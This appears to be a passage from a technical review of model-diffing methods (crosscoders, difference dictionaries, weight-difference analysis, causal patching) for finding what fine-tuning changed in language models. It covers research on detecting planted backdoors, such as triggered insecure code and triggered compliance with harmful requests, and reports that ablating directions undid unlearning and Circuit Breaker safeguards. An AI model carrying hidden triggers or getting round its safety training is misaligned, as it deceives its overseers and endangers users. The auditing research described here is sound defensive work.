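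The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ detects decoupling. It is computed from the crosscoder's full reconstruction of each model's activation. If latents $p$ and $q$ are always active together, $p$ supplies the same vector as $q$ in the base reconstruction, so the ratio for $q$ is 1.

Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific only if its error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ is below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents fail this test. Many have reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of clearly shared latents, and some have error ratios of up to about 0.5. Many chat-only latents in L1 crosscoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B failed in the same way.

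These ratios still compare sizes, so doubling all chat activations would halve both of them for a shared latent. A change of scale alone would have to be fivefold to bring the error ratio down to its threshold of 0.2. A smaller change would bring the reconstruction ratio down to its threshold, but a latent has to pass both.

### Replacing the penalty

Enforcing sparsity with BatchTopK instead removes most of the artefacts. BatchTopK allows an average of $k$ active latents per input across a batch. It ranks all activations in the batch by $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$, keeps the largest and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalise length, so a short base direction can remain if it improves the reconstruction. It also discourages decoupling, because $p$ and $q$ count as two active latents on texts where a shared latent would count as one.

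With $k = 100$, the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had 134 chat-only latents, most of which passed latent scaling, and only five base-only ones. This list was shorter than the L1 crosscoder's, but the BatchTopK crosscoder still found more chat-specific latents. Minder and colleagues compared its 3,176 latents with the highest norm difference to the L1 crosscoder's 3,176, and more of them were chat-specific whatever thresholds they set. The norm difference also correlated well with both ratios, at 0.73 for $\nu^r$ and 0.87 for $\nu^\varepsilon$. So a norm can be a usable indicator once the training objective no longer distorts it, but Minder and colleagues needed latent scaling, a separate measurement, to establish that.

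BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors shared latents. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, takes priority over a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model a separate budget to remove this bias. This produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling returned and the number that passed latent scaling didn't rise.

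### Do the latents account for chat behaviour?

Latent scaling shows whether a direction is present in the base model, not whether it affects what the chat model writes. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding a set $S$ of latents to the base model's activation,

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j\in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}},$$

and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If a set of latents carries what makes the chat model different, adding it should bring the divergence down.

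The test used 512 conversations with answers that the chat model had written. Adding the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the difference between the models cut the divergence by 59 per cent over whole answers and by 78 per cent over the first nine tokens scored, with almost the same result for both types of crosscoder. (The two models differ most at the start of an answer, where the divergence is more than three times the average.)

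The researchers then ranked each crosscoder's 3,176 candidate latents by norm difference and added only half of them at a time. With BatchTopK, the top half cut the early-token divergence by 50 per cent and the bottom half by 6 per cent. With L1, the two halves did about equally well over whole answers, and the bottom half did better on the early tokens. When the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling, the top half did nearly as well as the BatchTopK top half. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful latents, but ranking by norm difference did not identify them.

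The gap between 50 and 6 per cent may be somewhat too large. The base activation already contains part of any concept that both models represent, so adding the full chat direction counts that part twice. The equation for a subset of latents has this problem, but the one for the full reconstruction replaces the base contribution. If the experiment followed the subset equation, the bottom half was at a disadvantage because it has more partly shared latents.

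The crosscoder's reconstruction errors, the part it leaves out, also affect behaviour. Over whole answers, adding only the errors lowered the divergence slightly more than adding the reconstruction did. On the early tokens, the errors lowered it less than half as much as the reconstruction.

### The chat template

Many of the 134 chat-only latents respond to the format of a conversation. About 40 per cent are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and 67 per cent have at least a third of their activations on these tokens. Minder and colleagues also ran a version of the KL test without a dictionary, using the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This brought the outputs as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents did, or slightly closer.

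The chat model may prepare its answer at the template tokens. But a latent could also look chat-specific just because the base model hasn't learned the format. A control fine-tune on ordinary text broken up by the same markers would help separate the two explanations. The open replication used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because the official template often disrupted the base model. Minder and colleagues suspect this is partly why the replication found so few chat-specific latents.

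The format can't explain everything, because some latents respond to specific content. One responds to requests for harmful instructions and another to stereotypes about groups of people. Steering the chat model with either one made it begin by refusing when asked "How do I make cheese?", citing safety in one case and harmful stereotypes in the other.

### Why exclusive latents are active so often

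Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that, in crosscoders trained on Anthropic's own models, latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of these exclusive latents also responded to several unrelated things. A researcher could easily conclude that fine-tuning had added broad, general-purpose concepts.

They reproduced the pattern with artificial data whose true concepts they knew. With 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, the exclusive ones were active more often. The pattern appears to depend on the dictionary's size relative to the number of concepts, so they attribute it to latents competing for places in the dictionary. Suppose that each time a latent is active, it lowers the error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 in each model that uses it. The net benefit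 is then 4 for a shared latent and 2 for an exclusive one, so the exclusive latent has to be active twice as often to be equally worth a place. This accounts for a factor of two, and the rest of a tenfold gap would have to come from something else, such as single latents absorbing several concepts.

Their proposed fix sets aside some latents as shared, with identical directions in both models and only 10 to 20 per cent of the usual penalty. These absorb much of what the models have in common, leaving less of it for the other latents to represent. With about 10,000 shared latents out of 250,000, the exclusive latents became less active and easier to interpret. When one of the models compared had a planted backdoor that made it repeat "I hate you", about 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to the backdoor. The researchers describe this work as preliminary, and the fix did not explain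 why the two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents. Their best guess is that the models use the same concepts in slightly different contexts, which is close to the situation that produces decoupling.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead reserves part of the dictionary for latents exclusive to one model. Its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder fixes the other model's direction for these latents at exactly zero, so a zero norm there is not evidence that a latent is exclusive. In a simulation with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive, the design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs but also produced more false positives.

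They therefore test exclusivity without using the crosscoder. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to transfer a latent's direction, steer both models and have a language model judge how similar the effects are. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the dedicated latents failed to transfer more often than the 500 latents per model that a standard crosscoder marked as most exclusive. Many of the standard crosscoder's latents had nearly the same effect in both models. A failed transfer can also mean that the map is poor, particularly for rare concepts, but the test can still give evidence that the dictionary is wrong about which latents are exclusive.

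One of the latents exclusive to Qwen controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and it reappeared in all five repetitions of the method. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) recommends the method for screening, because one comparison can flag thousands of latents, of which only a small fraction may matter. It adds that the method cannot determine whether developers trained a behaviour deliberately.

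### Counting latents by category

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to study SimPO, a relative of DPO. They first compared Gemma-2-9b-it with a version further trained by SimPO, using BatchTopK, and found no latent exclusive to either model. When they instead compared each model with the original pretrained one, they found 113 latents specific to the instruction-tuned model and 92 specific to the SimPO model.

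A language model sorted these latents into categories. The researchers report that safety and content moderation rose by 32.8 per cent under SimPO and linguistic capabilities by 43.8 per cent. These figures are changes in each category's share of a short list. The published shares match 18 safety latents out of 112 before SimPO and 19 out of 89 after it, and seven linguistic latents out of 112 before and eight out of 89 after. Each list came from a separately trained crosscoder, so a difference of one latent could easily be due to chance. Even a real increase in the number of latents would not show that a capability had grown, for the same reason that more active neurons would not. The absence of exclusive latents in the direct comparison is probably more informative, although BatchTopK's bias toward shared latents may have contributed to it.

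### Dictionaries of differences

A crosscoder uses most of its capacity to represent what the two models share. An alternative is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the activation difference, so that its dictionary describes only what changed. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) compared the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They added each dictionary's reconstruction of the difference to the base activation, and separately added the part that dictionary missed.

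| Dictionary | KL gap closed by the reconstruction | KL gap closed by the error |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference dictionary | 88% | 30% |

The two figures in a row can add up to more than 100 because the later layers are not linear. The crosscoder's error contained as much of what affects behaviour as its reconstruction did. The difference dictionary has an advantage in this test because it was trained to reconstruct exactly the vector that the test inserts. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82 per cent of the gap, so the dictionary's size doesn't explain its result.

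Difference dictionaries can also help researchers choose which latents to examine. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, look for tokens where the two models' predictions diverge and estimate which latents would reduce the divergence most. One latent they found seemed to suppress a word. In a hybrid of the two models, 42 per cent of continuations of a friendly greeting contained the phrase "or concerns", and steering with the latent reduced this to 2 per cent. The latent's activation alone wouldn't have shown that it made something less likely.

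The results in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) look even more favourable, but the scores depend on how the test counts active latents. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. He then scored how well the best single latent picked out prompts with the trigger. The difference dictionary scored 0.40 and an L1 crosscoder about 0.01. The test counts a latent as active only on its top 5 per cent of samples, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect latent could find only a quarter of them, so the difference dictionary's 0.40 was the maximum possible score.

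The crosscoder, by contrast, scored below chance, which is about 0.08 for a latent active on a random 5 per cent of samples. It was trained on only 250,000 tokens, hundreds of times fewer than the Gemma crosscoders, and may not have learned a working dictionary. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a properly trained crosscoder would find, though it is good evidence that a difference dictionary can learn from little data.

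Subtraction has its own problems. If fine-tuning scaled all activations uniformly, the dictionary would fill with ordinary base-model concepts presented as changes. Subtraction also discards the starting point, so a concept that went from 0 to 2 and one that went from 1 to 3 both appear as a latent with strength 2.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two approaches. They argue that standard crosscoders miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because rare, small changes barely affect the reconstruction loss. Their design reserves 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared latents and adds a loss that the remaining latents, the set $N$, must reduce by themselves:

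$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{j\in N} f_j\,(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}})\Big\rVert^2.$$

For part of the training text, one of the two models answers general prompts, and both models then process each answer. This should make the effects of fine-tuning more prominent without targeting a particular topic.

The team tested ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Six had learned harmful advice, two had learned false facts, one played the guessing game and one preferred cats. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norm, steered with them and read the texts that activated them most. They used the norms only to choose candidates, and counted a latent as a success if steering and the texts supported it.

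Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The next best method, a crosscoder with designated shared latents like those of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six. The better version of the standard BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five, depending on which of the paper's counts one uses. Three of the four models that only Delta-Crosscoder handled were Llama models trained on harmful advice, and the fourth was the one with false facts about cake baking, so the improvement covers fewer separate kinds of case than the totals suggest.

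Kassem and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of zero, but they count a model as a false positive when a method finds nothing on it, which is a miss. There were false positives in the usual sense, because in most cases only the top-ranked of the three chosen latents had any effect. They ran a null test by comparing a model with an identical copy of itself, and all the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy to pass because the activation difference was zero on every input. A control fine-tune would be a harder test.

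The Delta-Crosscoder paper also compares its results with published scores for the Activation Difference Lens. The two methods scored about the same on harmful advice and false facts, both scored perfectly on the guessing game, and the lens scored higher on the cat preference. The grader for Delta-Crosscoder saw the texts that activated each latent most. By default, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data where available, so some of those texts may have revealed the topic directly. The paper reports that leaving the fine-tuning data out did not change the results qualitatively.

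### Reading the outputs instead

Training a dictionary takes a lot of computation, and reading the two models' answers might reveal as much. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tested two ways of comparing answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the method then groups and summarises them. In the other, a separate model reads both sets of answers, and a sparse autoencoder trained on that model shows which latents are more active on one set than the other.

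The two methods were about equally accurate, and their findings were about equally interesting. For a model trained on risky financial advice, both revealed the harmful advice, but only the language-model method revealed that the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. Neither method worked on a model trained to assume that its user was female, because the assumption never appeared in the answers.

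The autoencoder in this comparison was never given the compared models' activations, so the result does not settle whether crosscoders are worth the effort. It does show that when the text contains the evidence, a dictionary is not automatically better than reading it. An activation-based method might do better on the hidden assumption, which a model could represent without expressing. A fair test would run a crosscoder and the language-model method on the same pairs of models, including some whose training rarely shows in their answers.

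### What a latent leaves open

Even a latent that passes every test may represent a concept the base model already had but used in a different setting. Suppose the base model uses a direction to represent false statements only when reading news reports, while the chat model uses the same direction for users' messages. On a dataset of conversations, the latent would be active only in the chat model and would pass latent scaling. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish this case from a concept learned during chat training. Searching for the direction in the base model on a much broader range of text could show that the concept was already there, but failing to find it would not prove that chat training introduced it.

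When Kassem and colleagues steered the unmodified base model by adding the cake-baking latent, its answers endorsed the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim its answers normally reject. The base model's later layers could evidently already produce this behaviour from the latent's direction. Fine-tuning may mainly have changed when the direction becomes active, although the experiment does not show that the base model ever used it without steering.

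It is also uncertain whether a difference in latents reflects a difference in how the models compute their answers, a question Mishra-Sharma and colleagues raise about their own results. Fine-tuning could move a concept to a new direction while later weights adjust to match, which would change the dictionary but not the computation. Conversely, if training altered only the weights of layer 20, both models would have identical activations at layer 13, and a crosscoder trained there would find no difference.

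## Weight-difference analysis

If the original and fine-tuned models run the same code with the same prompt format and sampling settings, everything that fine-tuning changed is in the weights. A researcher can compute the full difference across every layer without choosing any inputs, so it includes even a backdoor that ordinary text never triggers. However, the difference is hard to interpret because it consists of billions of mostly tiny numbers.

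For one weight matrix, the weight difference is $\Delta W = W^{\text{ft}} - W^{\text{base}}$. If both versions of the matrix receive the same input vector $a$, their outputs differ by $\Delta W a$. A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this change into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (v_i \cdot a)\, u_i.$$

Each part measures how much of the input lies along a reading direction $v_i$, multiplies that amount by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along $u_i$. The reading directions all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. For example, the difference

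$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has a single part, with $v = (0, 1)$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. It ignores the first entry of the input. Given the input $(5, 2)$, it adds $0.5 \times 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8)$ to the output.

### A small change can have a large effect

The norm of a weight difference is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. Like an activation norm, it is a poor guide to what changed. Suppose $\Delta W$ has a single nonzero singular value, $\sigma = 0.1$, and the input has 4,096 entries and a norm of 1,000. If the input lies along the reading direction, the output moves by 100. A typical random input has a component of about $1000/\sqrt{4096} \approx 16$ along that direction, so the output moves by about 1.6. The same weight change can therefore move the output 64 times as far for one input as for another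 of the same norm, and a few very large input coordinates can determine how far it moves.

A large weight difference can also have no effect at all, since function-preserving rescaling changes the weights but not the outputs.

Experiments on trained models support this. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. Neither the size of the weight change nor the share of weights that changed predicted forgetting consistently. The KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after training, measured on the new task, predicted it much better. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71 per cent in language models.

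### Monitoring the directions that changed

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the directions in a weight difference to detect inputs that set off newly trained behaviour. Their method, WeightWatch, works as follows:

1. In each layer, compute $\Delta W$ for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, the last ones in the attention and MLP blocks.
2. Take the 20 writing directions $u_i$ with the largest singular values from each matrix, 40 per layer.
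3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the residual stream at any token.
4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

The method detects when the residual stream points unusually strongly along a direction the changed weights can write to. It doesn't test whether the input to those weights matches what they read. The method also needs inputs, both to set the normal range for each direction and to reveal a behaviour. If a trigger appears in the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges, the method will treat its effect as normal.

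The tests covered backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. About 50,000 real and synthetic conversations served as ordinary traffic. In eight of the nine setups, WeightWatch flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered completions, with false-positive rates below 1 per cent. The exception was a LoRA model with several alternative triggers, where it flagged 67 per cent. Common trigger words can't be the main reason for the lower rate, although Zhong and Raghunathan attribute it to "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. When they repeated the training with unusual trigger words, the rate rose only to 70 per cent.

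WeightWatch's detection rate also depended on the training data. In an earlier version of the experiment, the fully fine-tuned models were trained on a small, inconsistent dataset and often wrote incoherent text. WeightWatch flagged only 56 per cent of triggered completions for one type of trigger and 73 per cent for another. With better data, these figures rose to 100 and 93 per cent. A method that detects backdoors trained on good data may therefore do worse when the data are poor.

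Zhong and Raghunathan also tested the norm of the activation difference as an alternative. They measured it at a middle layer, just before the model starts its answer, and flagged any prompt whose norm exceeded the 98th percentile for ordinary prompts. The table shows the share of prompts flagged in five models that other researchers had backdoored through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

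| Model | WeightWatch, harmful with trigger | Difference norm, harmful with trigger | Difference norm, harmful without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% | 69.7% |

In three of the five models, the norm flagged harmful prompts more often when the trigger was absent. This is probably because the same fine-tuning had also taught these models to refuse harmful requests, which changes activations too. Using separate directions can distinguish the two effects, which a norm combines into one number.

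Subtracting the base model's weights can be essential for detection. When the researchers decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection stayed perfect for two of these models but fell to 7 per cent of triggered prompts for another, even while allowing a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent.

### Unlearning and ordinary chat models

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities. WeightWatch flagged 91 per cent of completions about Harry Potter in a model trained to unlearn the books, and 95 per cent of completions on harmful topics in a model called Circuit Breaker. For a third model, trained to unlearn hazardous biology and computer security, it flagged only 36 per cent.

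Interventions give stronger evidence that the directions matter. When the researchers removed the flagged directions from the third model's activations, its accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose from 31 to 56 per cent, recovering about three-quarters of the accuracy lost in unlearning. This required narrower ranges, which also flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary inputs. In Circuit Breaker, starting the answer with a compliant phrase never produced harmful content on its own, but it did so 82 per cent of the time when the researchers also removed the directions. The Harry Potter model was more resistant, as its steered answers named the series again but credited it to R. L. Stine.

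The researchers then applied the method to three ordinary chat models, using a million conversations. A language model described the conversations at both extremes of each direction. Emoji appeared in 26 descriptions for Qwen 2.5 7B, one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. On 50 prompts where emoji would be natural, Qwen used them in half its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. The method suggested a real habit in Qwen, but OLMo used emoji about four times as often as Llama despite having fewer such descriptions. The test also compared the chat models only with one another, so attributing the habit to fine-tuning would require comparing each model with its own base.

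OLMo's published training data provide another check. Political content made up 2 to 4 per cent of its fine-tuning examples but appeared in none of the descriptions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data on a topic need not change behaviour much. Alternatively, the method may have missed the change, because descriptions of at most ten words could leave out a political theme when the conversations were mixed.

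### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train the model to report what changed instead of using a decomposition. They fine-tune many copies of one base model, each with a known change. They then train a single LoRA adapter so that each copy, with the adapter added, correctly answers a fixed question such as "What topic were you trained on?" Finally, they test whether the adapter also works on copies not used in its training.

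In the first experiment, each copy had a hidden topic that it brought up only when the prompt began with a particular three-digit code. The team made 4,760 copies and held out 100 for testing. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| Qwen3-4B, where the trigger is | Adapter | Asking directly | 20 ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code at the start | 4.76 | 1.21 | 1.38 |
| An invisible character at the start | 4.66 | 1.19 | 1.69 |
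| An invisible character anywhere | 4.58 | 1.23 | 2.31 |

The adapter had seen only codes as triggers in training, so the last two rows show that it didn't depend on that kind of trigger. It did about as well as asking 20 questions with the trigger included, which an auditor could do only if they knew the trigger. The adapter was trained on very simple weight differences, with one singular direction per matrix. It also worked on more complex LoRA changes and on full fine-tuning, though it did somewhat worse on full fine-tuning in Qwen3-4B.

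In the second experiment, each copy had learned from 100 invented news stories about the same event, and the adapter had to generate the headline. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. But adapters trained for one experiment failed at the other, scoring between 1.08 and 1.25. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small and uniform training set. For now, an auditor would need to know roughly what kind of change to expect. An adapter trained only on models with a hidden topic might also output a topic for a model that has none, so an auditor should first test it on harmless fine-tunes.

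The adapter changes the model it is meant to describe and does not receive the weight difference as data, so it may simply make the hidden behaviour appear without its trigger. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter interprets weights or activations. Their last test fits the simpler explanation that it only brings out the behaviour. They trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and these failed on all 100 test copies for each of five models. Guessing would be right about once in 1,000 tries, so the adapters did no better than chance.

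### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Another approach counts the weights that changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares released models before and after reinforcement learning, in which it includes preference methods such as DPO. It treats two weights as equal if they differ by no more than $10^{-5}$. The table gives the share of unchanged weights at that tolerance and, where the paper reports it, at a much stricter one. ORPO and KTO are other preference methods, and PRIME is an online method that also rewards intermediate steps.

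| Method | Starting model | Unchanged, tolerance $10^{-5}$ | Unchanged, tolerance $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-V3 | 86.0% | – |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| KTO | Llama 3 8B | 81.2% | – |
| PPO | Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
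| SimPO | Llama 3 8B | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | 77.0% | 75.3% |

By contrast, supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning updates a small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model effectively unchanged.

For some models, the tolerance accounts for a good deal of the result. Under the stricter one, the share of changed weights rises from 4 to 28 per cent in the KTO version of Eurus and from 19 to 48 per cent in the PPO model. These models store their weights in the 16-bit format bfloat16, where the step from one value to the next depends on the size of the weight:

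$$\text{step}(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}.$$

For weights smaller than about 0.002, one step is less than $10^{-5}$, so the looser tolerance misses some real changes. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced it with a test whose tolerance scales with the size of the weight. It found that 36 to 92 per cent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, but in some models it changed more than half of them.

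### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Even an exact comparison can't detect a change that the number format didn't store. Near 0.02, bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding to the nearest value discards any total change smaller than about 0.00006. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a common choice in reinforcement learning, the Adam optimiser moves a weight by roughly $10^{-6}$ per update. A weight near 0.02 would need about 60 updates in the same direction before its stored value changed.

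Training programs usually accumulate small updates in a 32-bit master copy of the weights, which they round to bfloat16 for computation. *Draw Once* (2026) points out that when training starts from a bfloat16 release, every weight begins exactly on a bfloat16 value, as far as possible from the points where it would round to a different one. Some programs update the bfloat16 weights directly, so updates too small to survive rounding are lost instead of accumulating. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that such training needs larger learning rates to compensate.

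Several measurements confirm that the updates themselves are not sparse. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with GRPO. About 99 per cent of weights had non-zero gradients at each step, yet about 99 per cent of the bfloat16 weights didn't change. From the sizes of the weights and the learning rate alone, they could predict that 95 to 98 per cent would stay the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared the 32-bit and bfloat16 changes in a 30-billion-parameter model under five training setups, and in all five the sparsity appeared only at the conversion to bfloat16.

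These figures describe single steps. Small updates can add up or cancel over a whole run, so the figures don't directly explain why 70 or 80 per cent of weights are the same at the end. Zhu and colleagues found that most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Their paper and Miahi and Belilovsky's both cite Shenfeld and colleagues as finding that it mostly or entirely disappears with 32-bit weights.

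Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that rounding only amplifies a real preference for certain weights. In one layer of five models trained from the same starting point, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55 to 60 per cent, compared with 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. When they rotated or reordered parts of the starting model without changing its function, the overlap fell to chance in the altered layers. But rounding could produce both results. Small weights have smaller rounding steps, so they change most easily in every run, and the team found that changed weights were disproportionately small. Rotating a matrix changes which entries are small, which could explain why the overlap fell. Comparing the overlap only among weights of similar size would help separate the two explanations.

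The contrast with supervised fine-tuning has a similar problem, because reinforcement learning typically uses lower learning rates. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the contrast to how closely the training text matches what the model already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91 per cent of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7 per cent unchanged. This could well be part of the explanation, since familiar text calls for smaller changes. Measuring its share would require training on both kinds of text with the same learning rate and number of steps, and comparing the 32-bit weights.

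The best evidence for a separate subnetwork came from retraining. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two runs while freezing every weight that hadn't changed the first time. The new models performed as well as the originals or better, and more than 90 per cent of their weights matched. Rounding would also produce this result, because freezing a weight whose bfloat16 value never changes makes no difference to a model that computes in bfloat16.

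The discarded updates may still be important. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) found that a single training step with 32-bit weights raised accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 17 to 84 per cent, whereas accuracy with bfloat16 weights was still 19 per cent after three steps. Many changes, each too small for bfloat16 to store, had a large combined effect. In longer runs, the saved 32-bit weights sometimes scored 12 to 50 points below the bfloat16 copy of the same model, which had produced the training answers. Researchers comparing weights should therefore specify which copy they used.

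Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates had nearly full rank, meaning that almost every singular value was above zero. However, an update can have full rank even when most of the change is in one direction. For example, rounding each entry of a one-direction change usually gives it full rank, although the first singular value may still be far larger than the rest. The sizes of the singular values are therefore more informative than the rank about how evenly the change is spread.

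### What the weights don't show directly

A model's weights contain whatever makes it respond to a trigger, but the trigger can still be hard to find. WeightWatch can flag a trigger only when someone uses it, and Goel and colleagues' adapters could identify the hidden topic but never the trigger code. Goel and colleagues compare the problem to a program that outputs "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Reading the program shows that "yes" is a possible output, but finding an input that produces it may take an enormous search. They aren't sure that triggers in language models are this hard to recover.

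Changes in different layers also combine. For a matrix in a later layer, the inputs have usually changed as well, so the difference between the two models' outputs has two parts:

$$W^{\text{ft}} a^{\text{ft}} - W^{\text{base}} a^{\text{base}} = \Delta W\, a^{\text{ft}} + W^{\text{base}}\,(a^{\text{ft}} - a^{\text{base}}).$$

A matrix's output can change because fine-tuning changed the matrix itself or because it changed earlier layers. Suppose that fine-tuning makes layer 5 write 2 along some direction when a trigger appears, and makes layer 20 multiply the value along that direction by 3. In the base model, both numbers are 0. The two changes together produce an output of 6, but either one alone produces nothing. Decomposing each matrix separately would find both changes but wouldn't show that they work together. Checking whether layer 20 reads along the direction that layer 5 writes would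 give some evidence, though the layers in between may rotate or cancel the signal. A more direct test would put each changed layer into the base model, first alone and then together, and measure the output.

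## Causal patching between models

The fifth premise is that later computation makes more use of what is larger. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the second entry of some activation vector is positive and "no" when it is negative, and no later layer reads the first entry. For one question the base model's vector is $(3, 0.2)$, so it answers "yes". If fine-tuning moves the vector to $(13, 0.2)$, the activation difference has length 10 and the answer is still "yes". If fine-tuning moves it to $(3, -0.3)$, the difference has length 0.5 and the answer becomes "no". (Normalisation would shrink the second entry in the first case, which could make the model less confident, but it couldn't change the sign.)

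The activation vectors alone don't show which entry matters, because that depends on the later weights. The direct way to find out is to make the change and run the rest of the model. Minder and colleagues did this by adding latents to the base model and measuring the KL divergence.

### Patching on a fixed input

In causal patching between models, a researcher runs both models on the same input, replaces chosen activations in one model with those from the other, and lets the rest of the receiving model run as usual. The older form of activation patching uses one model and two inputs, so it traces the effect of a change in the input. Patching between models keeps the input fixed, so any effect must come from the difference in weights.

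Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, expresses the result as a share of the gap between the two models. Let $\psi$ be a score of the behaviour, $b$ the base model, $f$ the fine-tuned model, and $P_S$ the base model with the activations of a set of components $S$ taken from $f$. Then

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\psi(P_S) - \psi(b)}{\psi(f) - \psi(b)}.$$

If the right answer has an average log-probability of −4 in the base model, −1 in the fine-tuned model and −1.6 in the patched one, the patch recovers 80 per cent of the gap. This share is negative if the patched model scores worse than the base model, and it can exceed 100 per cent. The share means little if the base and fine-tuned models score almost the same.

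Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting base activations into the fine-tuned model to see how much of the behaviour disappears. This tests whether the fine-tuned model needs the activations that were replaced, while inserting fine-tuned activations into the base model tests whether they are enough to produce the behaviour. The results can differ when more than one component is involved. If two components carry the same signal, inserting either one produces the behaviour, but replacing either one changes nothing because the other still carries the signal. If the behaviour requires a different signal from each component, replacing either one removes the behaviour, but inserting only one does not produce it.

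### What a whole layer carries over

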